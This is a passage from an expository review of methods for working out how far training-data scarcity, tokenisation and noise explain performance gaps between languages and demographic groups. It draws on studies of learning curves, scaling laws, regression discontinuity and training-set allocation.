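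The same caution applies to their comparison of the two models. GPT-4o Mini produced about 41 times as many usable Fongbe words per request as Gemini, and Adjovi and colleagues suggest that a difference in training data could explain the whole gap. But Gemini's answers were also much shorter in Hausa, averaging 32 words against 155 for GPT-4o Mini, so the cause may have little to do with either language.

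Random errors in the measured amount of training data usually make the slope too shallow. If half the variation in the recorded amounts is noise, the expected slope is half the true one. Systematic errors can also flatten the slope. For example, if a developer samples each language in proportion to the square root of its web share, so that large languages don't dominate, a language with 100 times the web share of another gets only 10 times the training text. If that tenfold increase in text adds 5 points, a plot against web share will show only 2.5 points per tenfold increase. The rank correlation stays the same because the languages keep the same order.

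Michail and colleagues tested one model, gte-multilingual-base, for which the amount of training data in each language is published. Its scores correlated at 0.340 to 0.554 with the amount of pretraining text, depending on the test set, and at 0.619 to 0.681 with the amount of data in a later stage of training. The pretraining correlations are lower than those with CC-100, even though they use the model's actual data, possibly because the CC-100 results average the scores of 14 models, which reduces noise. The higher correlations for the later stage do not establish that it matters more. Languages with a lot of data at one stage probably have a lot at the other, so the stronger correlation can simply reflect which amount better measures a language's overall resources.

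### Related languages are not independent cases

An ordinary significance test treats every language as independent evidence, but related languages resemble one another in grammar, vocabulary and history. *Computational Typology* (2025) gives the example of a positive correlation between a language's number of speakers and its number of distinct sounds, which disappears once the analysis accounts for which languages are related. The correlation was probably a by-product of shared ancestry or geography. This correction still doesn't account for languages that have influenced each other through contact.

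One of the test sets in *ALEE* has 61 languages, including six written varieties of Romansh, a Swiss language with about 60,000 speakers. Five are regional, and the sixth is a standard form designed for communication between their speakers. All six have the lowest scores in the set and need the most tokens, so they pull the fitted line in the same direction.

A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much independent evidence a cluster of m similar cases contains when they are used to estimate an average:

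effective number of cases = m / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here r is the correlation between cases in the same cluster. If r is 0.9 for the six Romansh varieties, they count as 6/5.5, or about 1.1, independent cases. Researchers can allow for this by modelling ancestry, or by resampling whole families instead of individual languages when they calculate the uncertainty.

It can still be useful to compare closely related languages with each other, because they share a script and much of their grammar. Michail and colleagues report a correlation of −0.986 between the number of tokens and the score across the six Romansh varieties. Differences in language family are less likely to explain this correlation, but it is based on six points, and the varieties also differ in how many people write them and where.

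### Languages without a test

Benchmarks tend to leave out the languages with the fewest resources. *BLiMPPI* generally required a grammatically annotated collection of at least 100,000 words, and it left out Marathi and Galician because too little of their data had been annotated by hand. *ALEE*'s correlations with CC-100 also leave out languages that CC-100 doesn't list, although one of the test sets covers 275 languages.

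The effect on a measured gap can be large. Suppose models average 85% in well-resourced languages. For half of the low-resource languages, researchers have published both clean text and a test, and models average 75% in those. The other half have neither clean text nor a test, and models would average 45% in them. The measured gap is 10 points because it includes only languages with a test, while the gap for all low-resource languages is 25 points.

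### A non-significant correlation is not a zero correlation

With 33 languages, a correlation has to be above roughly 0.34 to be significant at the usual 5% level. But 33 languages are far too few to show that a model with a significant correlation of 0.40 differs from one with a nonsignificant correlation of 0.30. The result for Gemma and Apertus in *BLiMPPI* therefore doesn't establish that web data had no effect on their scores, or even that it had less effect than on Llama's.

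To support a claim about a difference, researchers have to test the difference itself. *Zero-Compute Cross-Lingual Transferability Estimation Using Typological Feature Proxies* (2026) does this for two ways of predicting how well training in one language carries over to another. Predictions from grammatical features had a rank correlation 0.085 higher than predictions from general information about the languages. Resampling the 24 languages gave a range for this difference from −0.11 to 0.41, so either method could be better.

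Even a large correlation can be non-significant when the sample is very small. *LAMB* (2026), a study of Latin language models, found no significant association between tokens per word and scores on a sentence-similarity task, with a correlation of 0.757 and a p-value of 0.139. A correlation of that size with that p-value implies only five data points. The 95% confidence interval then runs from about −0.38 to 0.98, so the result is compatible with no association or a very strong one.

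*The Token Tax* reports a different pattern. In all 50 of its regressions, for ten models on five subjects, accuracy was lower in languages with more tokens per word, but only 24 of the slopes were significant. The other 26 point the same way, so they aren't evidence that there is no relationship. However, the 50 results aren't independent, because the same languages and models appear in them repeatedly.

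### Which variables to adjust for

A causal graph makes these choices easier to see. A language's history and number of speakers influence how much text exists, which script it uses and how carefully its tests are made. The amount of text affects the model's score directly and through the tokeniser. Script and word structure also affect the tokeniser, and may affect the score in other ways, although researchers dispute how much word structure matters. The amount of text and the number of active researchers influence whether a test exists.

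To estimate the total effect of the amount of training data on scores, researchers should control for common causes of both, but not for variables through which the amount of data affects scores.

| Variable | Role | Adjust for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Script, language family, word structure | Linked to both data and scores through history | Yes |
| Quality of the test | Affects the measured score and shares causes with data | Yes |
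| Tokens per word | Carries part of the effect of data | No |
| Whether a test exists | Depends partly on data | No, and avoid selecting on it |

The total effect of more training data includes any gain from fitting a new tokeniser to the larger collection. The learning curves L_g(n) exclude that gain because they hold the tokeniser fixed. The effect without that gain is more relevant to a developer who will keep the existing tokeniser, but adjusting for tokens per word across languages is a poor way to estimate it, because tokens per word also reflects script and word structure.

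To adjust well, researchers need to measure the relevant variables, but they rarely record some of the important ones, such as how varied a language's web text is. They can avoid many of these problems by comparing items within one language, because every item then shares the same script and grammar.

### Comparing facts within one language

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, studied 32 English models that fill in a missing word. They could search the models' training text, which was Wikipedia and a collection of books. Among other things, they asked whether a model gives an answer because it often appears in the same sentence as the subject, regardless of what is being asked about that subject.

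Their method uses a standard formula called back-door adjustment:

P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ_z P(Y | X = x, Z = z) · P(Z = z)

do(X = x) means setting X to x, as an experimenter would, instead of observing it. The formula compares cases with the same value of the confounders Z, then averages the results, weighting each value by how common it is. Here, X is whether an answer is the one that appears most often with the subject, Y is whether the model gives that answer, and Z is roughly how many sentences contain both the subject and the answer, sorted into five ranges.

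For each subject, Elazar and colleagues compared the two names that appear with it most often. Safari, for example, appears in 269 sentences with Apple and 256 with Google. They asked the model about each subject in several ways, including questions with a different answer, such as who Safari "was sold to". If the model also outputs Apple for that question, it is probably relying on how often the names appear together.

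Being the most frequent companion raised the chance that BERT-base would give an answer by 18.5 percentage points. The effect averaged 17.8 points across 25 similar models trained from different random starting points, but was only 5.8 points for a version of RoBERTa. Across the 25 models, it also varied by type of fact, averaging 57.6 points for capital cities and 1.9 for places of birth. In untrained models with random weights, it was within half a point of zero.

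The method assumes that the researchers have measured every confounder, which no test on the same data can confirm. They also recorded the confounder they did measure only in broad ranges. Paris shares 31,535 sentences with France and 3,042 with Germany, but both pairs fall into the top range, so the adjustment treats them as equal. The models with random weights show that the effect comes from training, but the cause could still be something else in the text that varies with these counts.

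The outcome measured is also which answer a model gives, not its accuracy. A strong association between two names can produce wrong answers as well as right ones, so the result is evidence that the content of the training data shapes predictions, but it doesn't estimate how many errors more text would remove for a group. Testing that directly requires retraining models with documents removed or added.

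### Comparing strings on either side of a vocabulary cut-off

*Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of the tokeniser from that of data. Common tokenisers build their vocabulary by adding one string of characters at a time, in a fixed order, until they reach a size chosen in advance, such as 32,000. A string just before the cut-off becomes a single token, while one just after it stays in two pieces. The two strings are otherwise much alike, and they appear about equally often in the training text.

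Lesci and colleagues continued the ranking past the cut-off to find the strings that would have come next. They then looked for a jump in how well the model predicts strings at that point, using a window of 5,000 strings around it. This is called a regression discontinuity design, and the equation is

average log-probability = f(rank) + ψ · W

where W is 1 if the string is in the vocabulary and 0 if it is not. The function f captures the gradual change from common strings to rarer ones, and ψ is the size of the jump.

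In a model with 57 million parameters, strings in the vocabulary had an average log-probability of −7.72, compared with an estimated −10.60 if they had not had their own token. The difference is 2.88, so having its own token made a string about 17 times as probable. In a model with 850 million parameters, the difference was about 1, which made a string about 2.7 times as probable. A perfect model would show no difference, because the characters are the same either way.

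The key assumption is continuity, meaning that without the cut-off, predictability would change smoothly with rank. This is plausible, since the developer picks the vocabulary size without looking at the strings near the cut-off. It would fail if something else that affects prediction also changed abruptly there. The estimate was unstable when Lesci and colleagues used fewer than 500 strings, but became stable once they used at least 1,000 on each side of the cut-off.

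This is stronger evidence than a correlation between tokens per word and scores, but it covers only English and only strings near the cut-off. Lesci and colleagues suggest that the same effect could harm languages whose words tokenisers split into many pieces. But the effect of splitting a fairly rare English string in two may not predict the effect of splitting a Nepali word into five.

Regmi and colleagues tested the Nepali case more directly. They trained 268-million-parameter models that differed only in their tokeniser, and measured loss per byte instead of per token. With equal computing power, the model with the corrected rule had a 4.43% lower loss on new Nepali text. It had also trained on more text, because its tokeniser used fewer tokens per word. But its loss was still lower when the model with the letters-only rule was trained on the same text, which took 1.59 times as much computing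 power.

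## Estimating how much error more data would remove

A correlation across languages uses only one point from each language's learning curve. Researchers can instead trace a single group's curve by training the same kind of model on samples of different sizes, then extend the curve to larger samples than anyone has collected. The extended curve is useful only if it separates the error that more data would remove from the error that would remain.

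### Noise, bias and variance

Chen and colleagues divide each group's error into noise, bias and variance. They define these terms using a hypothetical set of models of the same kind, each trained on a different random training set of the same size. The main prediction for a patient is the average of the models' predictions, or the majority vote if the answer is yes or no. The optimal prediction is the one with the lowest expected error given the patient's recorded inputs.

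| Part | What it measures | What usually reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise (N) | How far real outcomes fall from the optimal prediction | Measuring something new |
| Bias (B) | How far the main prediction is from the optimal one | A more suitable kind of model |
| Variance (V) | How far individual models fall from the main prediction | More training data |

For squared error, the parts simply add up, and so do the differences between groups 0 and 1:

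error gap = (N_0 − N_1) + (B_0 − B_1) + (V_0 − V_1)

For yes-or-no predictions, the sum of noise, bias and variance needs an adjustment. Suppose a patient has a 30% risk of dying, so the optimal prediction is survival and the noise is 0.3. If 80% of the models predict survival, the bias is 0 and the variance is 0.2. The error is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38, which is less than the sum of 0.5 because a model that departs from the optimal prediction is sometimes right by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore multiply the noise by 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, which gives 0.18 + 0.2 = 0.38. If most of the models depart from the optimal prediction, variance is subtracted, because disagreement then produces some correct answers.

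Chen and colleagues also use the decomposition to prove that the best predictor cannot have equal errors across groups if their noise is unequal. That predictor has no bias or variance, so its error gap is N_0 − N_1, the difference in noise between the groups.

Data scarcity can cause bias as well as variance. Suppose a symptom that nearly always precedes death appears in 1 of every 10,000 records. About 90% of training sets with 1,000 records contain no example of it, so most models miss it and their majority vote is wrong. This error counts as bias under the definitions above, although more data would remove it. A learning curve includes the whole effect of more data, whichever part of the error it reduces.

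### Fitting a learning curve for each group

Chen and colleagues assume that each group's error follows an inverse power law once the training set is large enough:

error(n) = α·n^(−β) + δ

Here α sets the size of the error that more data can remove, and β sets how fast that error shrinks. With β = 0.5, four times as much data halves it. The constant δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data, made up of noise and any remaining bias. At that point, the gap between two groups would be the difference between their values of δ.

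To fit the curve, they hold out at least 20% of the data for testing and draw training sets of several sizes from the rest. They train a model on each set, average each group's error over 50 repetitions, and choose the α, β and δ that best fit the averages.

Sampling the whole dataset in this way makes every group grow together, so a group's curve includes whatever the model learns about it from the other groups. In preliminary tests, training a separate model for each group increased the error of both groups, because neither model could learn from the other group's data. The curve therefore forecasts the effect of collecting more records in the same proportions. Forecasting the effect of collecting records from only one group requires experiments that change that group's share of the training set.

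A gap at one sample size can also be a poor predictor of the gap at another, because two power-law curves can cross twice. For example, 100/n² + 1 and 50/n cross near n = 2 and n = 48.

### Results for income, intensive care and book reviews

The first dataset has census records for 32,561 people, and the task is to predict whether each person earns more than $50,000 a year. A false negative is a high earner whom the model classifies as a low earner, and a false positive is the reverse. The model did not use sex as an input.

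| Error | Men | Women | Gap | Predicted gap with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False negatives | 38.8% | 44.8% | 6.0 points | About 4 points |
| False positives | 11.1% | 3.3% | 7.8 points | About 8 points |

The false-negative gap fell by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. More census records of the same kind would therefore probably narrow this gap a little further but leave the false-positive gap unchanged. The remaining 6-point false-negative gap has a margin of error of about 7 points, based on margins of 2.6 points for men and 6.4 for women and assuming the two errors are independent.

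Among executives and managers, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women and 15.7% of high-earning men. In all other occupations the figures were closer, at 54.3% and 46.1%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the recorded inputs may predict managers' pay better for men than for women, in which case collecting more detailed job categories would help.

In the second dataset, a model predicted which of 25,879 intensive-care patients would die in hospital, using the notes from their first 48 hours. Larger groups did not always have lower error. Hispanic patients had the lowest error with only 832 records, compared with 18,377 for White patients. Patients recorded as "Other" had both the highest error and the highest death rate (18.4%). But death rates can't fully explain the differences in error, because Black and Hispanic patients had similar death rates (10.9% and 10.3%) and very different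 errors.

Larger training sets reduced the error in every ethnic group and narrowed some of the gaps between groups. For cancer patients, whose error ranged from 12% to 30% across the groups, more records did not seem to help. Chen and colleagues recommend collecting laboratory results and fuller medical histories for these patients instead. This advice is reasonable, but the evidence for the smallest groups is limited because a 20% test set contains about 166 Hispanic patients, only some of whom had cancer.

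The third task was to predict the star rating of 13,244 book reviews from their text. Only 18% of the reviews were of books by women, and the squared error was 0.358 for those and 0.224 for books by men. The fitted curves leveled off at almost the same error, 0.0013 for women's books and 0.0011 for men's, which would mean that scarcity caused almost all of the gap. In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues held the number of reviews of men's books at 1,939 and increased the number for women's books from a tenth of that to 1,939. The error for women's books fell well below that for men's books.

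The second experiment is stronger evidence because it directly measures the effect of adding data. The fitted final levels are hard to believe. A squared error of 0.0011 corresponds to a typical error of 0.03 stars, and people who write similar reviews surely differ by more than that in their ratings.

### One gap with two correct answers

Even when researchers know the curves exactly, the share of a gap due to scarcity depends on which comparison they make. Suppose group A has α = 2, β = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, and group B has α = 2, β = 0.4 and δ = 0.08. The developers have 100,000 examples from A and 1,000 from B.

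| | Error with 1,000 examples | Error with 100,000 examples | Error with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.113 | 0.056 | 0.050 |
| Group B | 0.206 | 0.100 | 0.080 |

The observed gap in error between B and A is 0.206 − 0.056, or about 0.150. If B had as much data as A, the gap would be 0.100 − 0.056 = 0.044. More data would have removed 0.106 of the 0.150, so scarcity explains 71% of the gap. If the researcher instead cuts A's data to 1,000 examples, the gap is 0.206 − 0.113 = 0.093. The cut removes 0.057, so by this measure scarcity explains 38%.

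Both calculations compare 1,000 examples with 100,000, but on different curves. The additional 99,000 examples reduce B's error by 0.106 and A's by 0.057. The two answers would agree only if these reductions were equal.

A developer deciding whether to collect data from B needs the 71% figure, because it predicts the effect of the new data. The comparison behind the 38% figure is useful for learning how the groups differ when data is scarce, for example to judge whether a method that works with 1,000 examples from A will also work with 1,000 from B. This comparison is also easier to make, because the other requires extending B's curve to 100 times the available data.

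### Why the final level is hard to estimate

That extension can go badly wrong. The table compares B's true curve with another curve, 1.33·n^(−0.27), which has a final level of zero.

| Examples from B | True curve | Alternative curve |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 500 | 0.247 | 0.248 |
| 1,000 | 0.206 | 0.206 |
| 100,000 | 0.100 | 0.059 |

Between 250 and 1,000 examples, the curves differ by less than 0.002. Detecting a difference that small in an error rate of about 25% would require a test set of nearly 200,000 cases. Yet the alternative curve implies that scarcity explains 98% of the gap, while the true figure is 71%. Chen and colleagues also found, in simulated data where they knew the noise in each group, that curves fitted to smaller samples did not recover the final levels accurately.

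A well-estimated δ would still combine noise with bias that more data would not remove. A straight line fitted to a curved relationship stays wrong however much data it has, and the bias may be larger for one group. Comparing different kinds of model helps to separate noise from bias. Under squared error, noise is the same for every model that uses the same inputs, so if a more flexible model levels off at a lower error, the difference must be due to bias. The error at which the best model levels off is only an upper limit on the noise, because that model may also be biased.

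Researchers can also try to estimate noise directly. One method finds people with similar records and checks how often their outcomes differ. But the income data has 105 features, so few people have closely matching records, and the method may count as noise some differences that a good model could explain. Chen and colleagues tried several methods on the income data, two of which gave both lower and upper limits on the noise.

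| Method | Noise for men | Noise for women |
|---|---|---|
| Similar records (nearest neighbours) | 10% to 19% | 4% to 7% |
| Overlap between the two outcomes' distributions (Bhattacharyya distance) | 0.1% to 4.0% | 0.1% to 2.7% |

For each sex the two ranges do not overlap, so at least one method must be wrong. Both methods and a third give men the higher upper limit, so the ranking is more credible than the estimated amounts. Without assumptions about how the data is distributed, no method's estimate is guaranteed to approach the true noise as the sample grows.

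### Gaps caused by noisy measurements

A gap that would remain with unlimited data doesn't have to mean that one group's data is worse. In *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, Khani and Liang (2020) prove that equally noisy measurements can produce such a gap even when the relationship between inputs and outcome is the same in both groups.

In the main example, the outcome equals a hidden quantity z, such as a student's knowledge of a subject. The model's only input is x = z + u, such as an exam score, where u is random noise with a variance of 1 for everyone. Two thirds of the students are in a majority group whose knowledge has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.5. The rest are in a minority group whose knowledge has a mean of 4 and a variance of 1. Over all students, z has a mean of 2 and a variance of 8/3.

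An extreme exam score is partly luck, so the best straight line pulls every prediction towards the overall mean:

slope = Var(z) / (Var(z) + Var(u)) = (8/3) / (11/3) = 8/11

prediction = 6/11 + (8/11)·x

The overall mean is closer to the majority's mean, so the line overestimates the majority by 0.27 on average and underestimates the minority by 0.55. The expected squared error is 0.64 for the majority and 0.90 for the minority. Adding more students would not change these figures, because the calculation already assumes unlimited data.

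If each student's group is also an input, the model can shift the line for each group. The average overestimate and underestimate disappear, and the squared errors fall to 0.34 and 0.52. But the model's predictions for two students with the same knowledge in different groups now differ by 1.8 points on average. Khani and Liang therefore describe a conflict between equal treatment of groups and equal treatment of similar individuals.

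Fitting a separate line to each group, with its own slope, would reduce the errors to 0.33 for the majority and 0.50 for the minority. If knowledge and exam noise both follow normal distributions, no predictor can achieve lower errors from one exam. The remaining gap between the groups is noise in Chen and colleagues' sense. It arises because the minority's knowledge varies more, so the same exam leaves more of it uncertain. Averaging two exams would halve the noise variance and reduce the errors to 0.25 for the majority and 0.33 for the minority, a larger improvement for the minority.

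Khani and Liang also added noise to real data. This widened the gap in squared error when they predicted crime rates in American communities, where the groups differed considerably in their means and variances. It did not widen the gap between men and women, who had nearly the same averages, when they predicted law students' grades. The pattern matches the theory, although these datasets don't satisfy the assumptions of the proof and their inputs were already noisy.

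### Scoring individual examples

A group's error rate conceals which of its cases the model gets wrong and why. Seedat, Bica and colleagues (2022), in *Data-IQ*, score each training example by saving the model at E points during training. At each point e, they record p_e, the probability the model gives to the example's recorded label. They then calculate three quantities:

average confidence: p̄ = (1/E) Σ p_e

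data uncertainty: (1/E) Σ p_e(1 − p_e)

model uncertainty: (1/E) Σ (p_e − p̄)²

Seedat and colleagues argue that more examples can reduce model uncertainty, while only better inputs can reduce data uncertainty. An example is easy if its average confidence is high and its data uncertainty is below the dataset's median. It is hard if its data uncertainty is below the median and its average confidence is low, which means the model is confidently wrong. All other examples are ambiguous. Four invented patients illustrate the scores:

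| Probability of the recorded outcome during training | Average confidence | Data uncertainty | Model uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 throughout | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.5 throughout | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.05 throughout | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

The first patient is easy, the second is ambiguous and the third is hard. An earlier method, Data Maps, used model uncertainty to find ambiguous examples. It would miss the second patient because the model's prediction for that patient is consistently uncertain.

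In a prostate cancer dataset, ambiguous patients had similar records but different outcomes. Hard patients had the opposite outcome from the one their records suggested, such as surviving a severe cancer. A model was right for 74.0% of ambiguous patients and 93.5% of the rest. As Seedat and colleagues added informative inputs to another medical dataset one at a time, the share of ambiguous patients fell. Adding patients could increase that share, because a larger dataset contains more people with similar records and different outcomes.

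This supports their interpretation of ambiguity as a lack of information, but the scores still come from a model trained on limited data. The fourth patient in the table might be classed as ambiguous even though the model eventually learned the case. In a small group, a model may stay near 0.5 only because it was trained on too few similar cases to learn the difference.

Hard examples pose a similar problem. Seedat and colleagues attribute them to randomness, but a rare, learnable case can have the same score as a mislabelled one. Suppose a patient with a mild illness died, and the model put the probability of death at 5% throughout training. The patient may have had a rare complication that appears only once in the data, or the hospital may have recorded the outcome wrongly.

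Adding similar cases and retraining the model can distinguish a rare case from a mislabeled one. If 50 more patients with the complication mostly die, the model should learn the pattern, and its confidence in the first patient's recorded death should rise. If that label was wrong, most of the 50 will survive and the confidence will stay low. The test works only if the hospital records the complication. Otherwise the researcher can't find similar patients, and the model can't distinguish them from other patients.

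When researchers can't get new cases of a rare complication, they can remove all but a few cases of a common one. If the remaining cases now score as hard, scarcity can cause hard scores, so a hard score for a rare case is weak evidence of noise.

### Learning curves for languages

Language models complicate the curve in two ways. Their loss depends on the size of the model as well as the amount of text, and they can learn about one language from text in another. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, accounted for both. They ran 774 training experiments with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and fitted this equation for each language:

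L = E + A/N^α + B/D_eff^β

N is the number of parameters and E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text. D_eff is the effective amount of data, which counts text in other languages at a discount:

D_eff = own text + Σ τ_i · (text in language i) + τ_other · (all remaining text)

If the weight τ for English were 0.02, 100 billion tokens of English would be worth 2 billion tokens of Swahili. A negative weight would mean that training on English makes the model worse at Swahili.

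The equation also discounts repetition, which matters for languages with little text. If a model reads U different tokens more than once, for a total of D tokens, they count as

U · [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(D/U − 1)))/λ]

With λ = 1, a billion tokens read four times count as 1.95 billion, and further repetition cannot raise the total above 2 billion.

Counting transfer between languages improved the predictions. On language mixtures not used for fitting, the equation explained 82% of the variation in loss when three other languages had their own weights, and 66% when all other languages shared one weight. A language with well-resourced relatives may therefore have much more effective data than an isolated language with the same amount of text. The isolated language would then look harder to learn, when the main difference is that it gets less transfer from other languages.

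Longpre and colleagues also separated the effect of sharing a model. They fitted an equation in which the number of languages K changes both the model-size term and the data term:

L = L_∞ + A·K^0.11/N^α + B·K^(−0.04)/D^β

D is the amount of text per language. Going from 10 languages to 50 raises the model-size term by 19% and lowers the data term by 6%. The increase is an effect of the model's design, because a larger model can offset it. The data term falls because training on some languages improves performance on others.

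Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ShapleyLaw*, measured transfer with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. In principle, they train a model on every combination of languages and average how much adding language i lowers the loss on language j. Seven languages need 127 models, but an estimate from a single training run came close to the exact values. They rescale the results so that the most helpful language gets φ_ij = 1, and predict the loss on language j as

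L_j = (E_j + A_j/N^α_j + B_j/D^β_j) · Θ_j^(−γ_j), where Θ_j = Σ p_i·φ_ij

Here p_i is language i's share of the training text and D is the total amount. In one comparison, Cao and colleagues trained two models on mixtures that were half Chinese, with almost all the rest Spanish in one and Japanese in the other. The model trained with Japanese predicted Chinese much better, probably because the two languages share many written words.

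### Can the fitted constants measure difficulty?

The values of E in *ATLAS* are evidence against treating it as the intrinsic difficulty of a language, even though E is the loss that no amount of data would remove. Longpre and colleagues fitted each language under three conditions, using a loss designed not to depend on the tokeniser's vocabulary.

| Language | Tokens available | E: own tokeniser, own text | E: multilingual tokeniser, own text | E: multilingual tokeniser, mixed text |
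|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.8 trillion | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.00 |
| Chinese | 125 billion | 1.08 | 1.18 | 0.39 |
| Hindi | 7.9 billion | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| Swahili | 770 million | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Taken literally, this would mean that a large enough model with enough text could predict every word of Swahili perfectly, which is impossible because writers of any language have choices about what to say next. Adding other languages to the training data also can't make English perfectly predictable if it is unpredictable when a model trains on it alone.

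The zeros probably arise because a slower decline can compensate for a lower constant in the fit. For a model with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens, the English equation with E = 0.67 predicts a loss of 0.76, and the one with E = 0.00 predicts 0.82. The predictions differ by only 0.06, although the constants differ by 0.67. The exponents are also hard to interpret. Longpre and colleagues describe the curves for models trained on one language as nearly parallel, which suggests similar returns to extra data, but the fitted exponents range from 0.26 for Swahili to 0.64 for French.

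The main experiments in *ShapleyLaw* all use 100 billion tokens of training text, so B_j/D^β_j is the same number in every run for a given language. The fit can therefore determine only the sum of this term and E_j, not how much of that sum more text would remove.

The two equations also give different predictions for unlimited data. In *ATLAS*, help from other languages counts as extra data, so its effect fades as the language's own text grows. In *ShapleyLaw*, the transfer term multiplies the whole loss, including E_j, so a language with a poor mixture would keep a higher loss however much data was added. Both equations fit their own experiments well, with R² values of about 0.98 or higher in the main tests, so a good fit at the sizes tested doesn't show whether a gap would remain with unlimited data.

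Cao and colleagues call a language "intrinsically harder" if a model trained only on that language has a higher loss. But all their models use the same tokeniser, and loss per token depends on how the tokeniser splits each language's text. A fairer test of any such measure would apply it to cloned languages, which are exact copies of a language written with separate symbols. The measure should rate both copies as equally difficult, however much text each one has.

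Fitted curves are more trustworthy when they predict the results of training runs that researchers can carry out. Cao and colleagues used several methods to choose a mixture of ten languages, then trained a model on each mixture. The total loss over the ten languages was 24.11 for the mixture chosen with *ShapleyLaw*, 24.44 for equal shares, and 25.35 for the mixture chosen with *ATLAS*, where lower is better. The *ATLAS* equation had fitted other training runs closely, but the mixture chosen with it here did worse than equal shares.

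## Changing a group's share of the training set

Researchers can change how much of the training set comes from each group, retrain the model and measure how each group's error changes. This doesn't require extending a curve to amounts of data that nobody has. Most of these experiments use classifiers, which sort inputs into categories such as "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia", because researchers have enough compute to train hundreds of them.

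### The basic experiment

The researcher fixes the training set's size, say at 10,000 chest X-rays, and varies the fraction that comes from one group, called the group's allocation. One training set has no women, the next has 10% women, and so on up to 100%. The researcher trains a model on each set, repeats the series with different random samples and starting points, and plots each group's error against its allocation. The training set can't be larger than the number of examples available from the smaller group, because that group has to fill the whole set when its allocation is 100%.

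Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020), in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, ran this experiment for 14 chest diseases, with 20 random splits of the data. They measured AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random image with the disease than to a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. When images from one sex made up a quarter of the training set, the average AUC for that sex was significantly lower than when the shares were equal. Raising that share from half to all of the images did not significantly change the average AUC for that sex.

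A fixed budget changes two things at once. Raising the share of women from 20% to 50% in a set of 10,000 adds 3,000 X-rays of women and removes 3,000 of men. For each X-ray swapped in this way,

change in women's error = (effect of one more X-ray of a woman) − (effect of one more X-ray of a man)

If the curve is flat, the two effects are equal, but both could be zero or both could be large. If women's error falls, their own X-rays may be helping, or the men's X-rays may have been increasing it. Other designs can separate these possibilities.

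| Design | Group's own data | Other data | What a lower error for the group means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | More | Less | Own examples are worth more than the others |
| Add | More | Same | More of the group's data helps |
| Remove | Same | Less | The other data was doing harm |

The learning curve L_g(n) describes the adding design, because it holds the rest of the training set fixed. It therefore predicts what a developer would gain by collecting more data from the group, as in Chen and colleagues' experiment with reviews of women's books. A developer deciding how to divide a fixed budget among groups would use the swapping design instead.

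### Separate terms for a group's own data and for all data

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, varied the allocation on five datasets, with ten trials at each setting. They also varied the total size of the training set, and fitted this equation to the results:

error_g ≈ σ_g²·n_g^(−p_g) + τ_g²·n^(−q_g) + δ_g

Here n_g is the number of examples from group g, and n is the total across all groups. The first term is the error that only data from group g can remove, the second is the error that data from any group can remove, and δ_g is the error that would remain with unlimited data.

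In one dataset, a model predicted whether the subject of a photograph moves by air or by land, and the groups were animals (birds and horses) and vehicles (planes and cars). The fitted τ was practically zero for both groups, so photographs of vehicles did almost nothing for performance on animals. For animals the exponent p was 0.47, so quadrupling the number of animal photographs would roughly halve the first term. In the fit for book reviews, by contrast, the total number of reviews mattered for both history and fantasy books, so reviews of one genre also helped with the other.

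A fixed-budget curve can't separate the equation's second and third terms, because both are constant when n is fixed and only the first term varies with the allocation. Suppose one group's error is 20/√n and another's is always 0.20. With 10,000 examples in total, both errors are 20% however the examples are allocated, so the groups' fixed-budget curves are identical. With 40,000 examples, the first group's error would fall to 10% and the second's would stay at 20%.

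Fitting the whole equation could in principle tell them apart, but Rolf and colleagues warn that the estimates are unstable and that many combinations of values fit about equally well. The fitted final level was 0.41 stars for history books and zero for fantasy, but the fantasy estimate had a standard deviation of 0.72 stars, so the two can't be compared. This is probably because fantasy's own-data term had an exponent of only 0.020. Doubling the number of fantasy reviews would lower that term by about 1.4%, so it is almost impossible to distinguish from a constant.

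They also tested how well a small first sample predicts the best allocation for a larger one. They drew 2,500 reviews of each genre, fitted the equation, and calculated the allocation that would minimize the worse-off genre's error. For a new training set of 5,000 reviews, the recommended share of one genre ranged from 0.02% to 4% across ten draws. For 40,000 reviews, it ranged from 0.002% to 82%. On average, the recommended allocations still gave a lower error for the worse-off genre than equal shares did, but a developer with only one sample has little reason to trust the resulting allocation.

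The equation also implies that a small group should often get more than its share of the population, even if the aim is to reduce the average error over everyone. If all groups have the same exponent p, and γ_g is group g's share of the population, the best allocation is proportional to

(γ_g·σ_g²)^(1/(p + 1))

With p = 1 and equal values of σ, a group that makes up 10% of the population should supply 25% of the training set, because the first examples from a group reduce its error the most. The final level δ_g does not appear in the formula, so a group gets no extra examples for having errors that no amount of data can remove.

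### Many groups do as well without their own data

Each of these datasets had only one pair of groups. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared many ways of dividing the same data into groups, such as by sex, age or the position of the X-ray machine. It used four datasets: coloured images of handwritten digits, chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions, and online comments that a model had to classify as toxic or not.

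They first trained a model on a random sample of the data, then fine-tuned it on sets with 11 allocations, where a group's share ranged from 0% to 100%. For each allocation, they fine-tuned three starting models on three samples each, making nine runs. They fitted a straight line to each group's accuracy as a function of its share. The slope is the change in accuracy when the group's share of the fine-tuning set goes from 0% to 100%.

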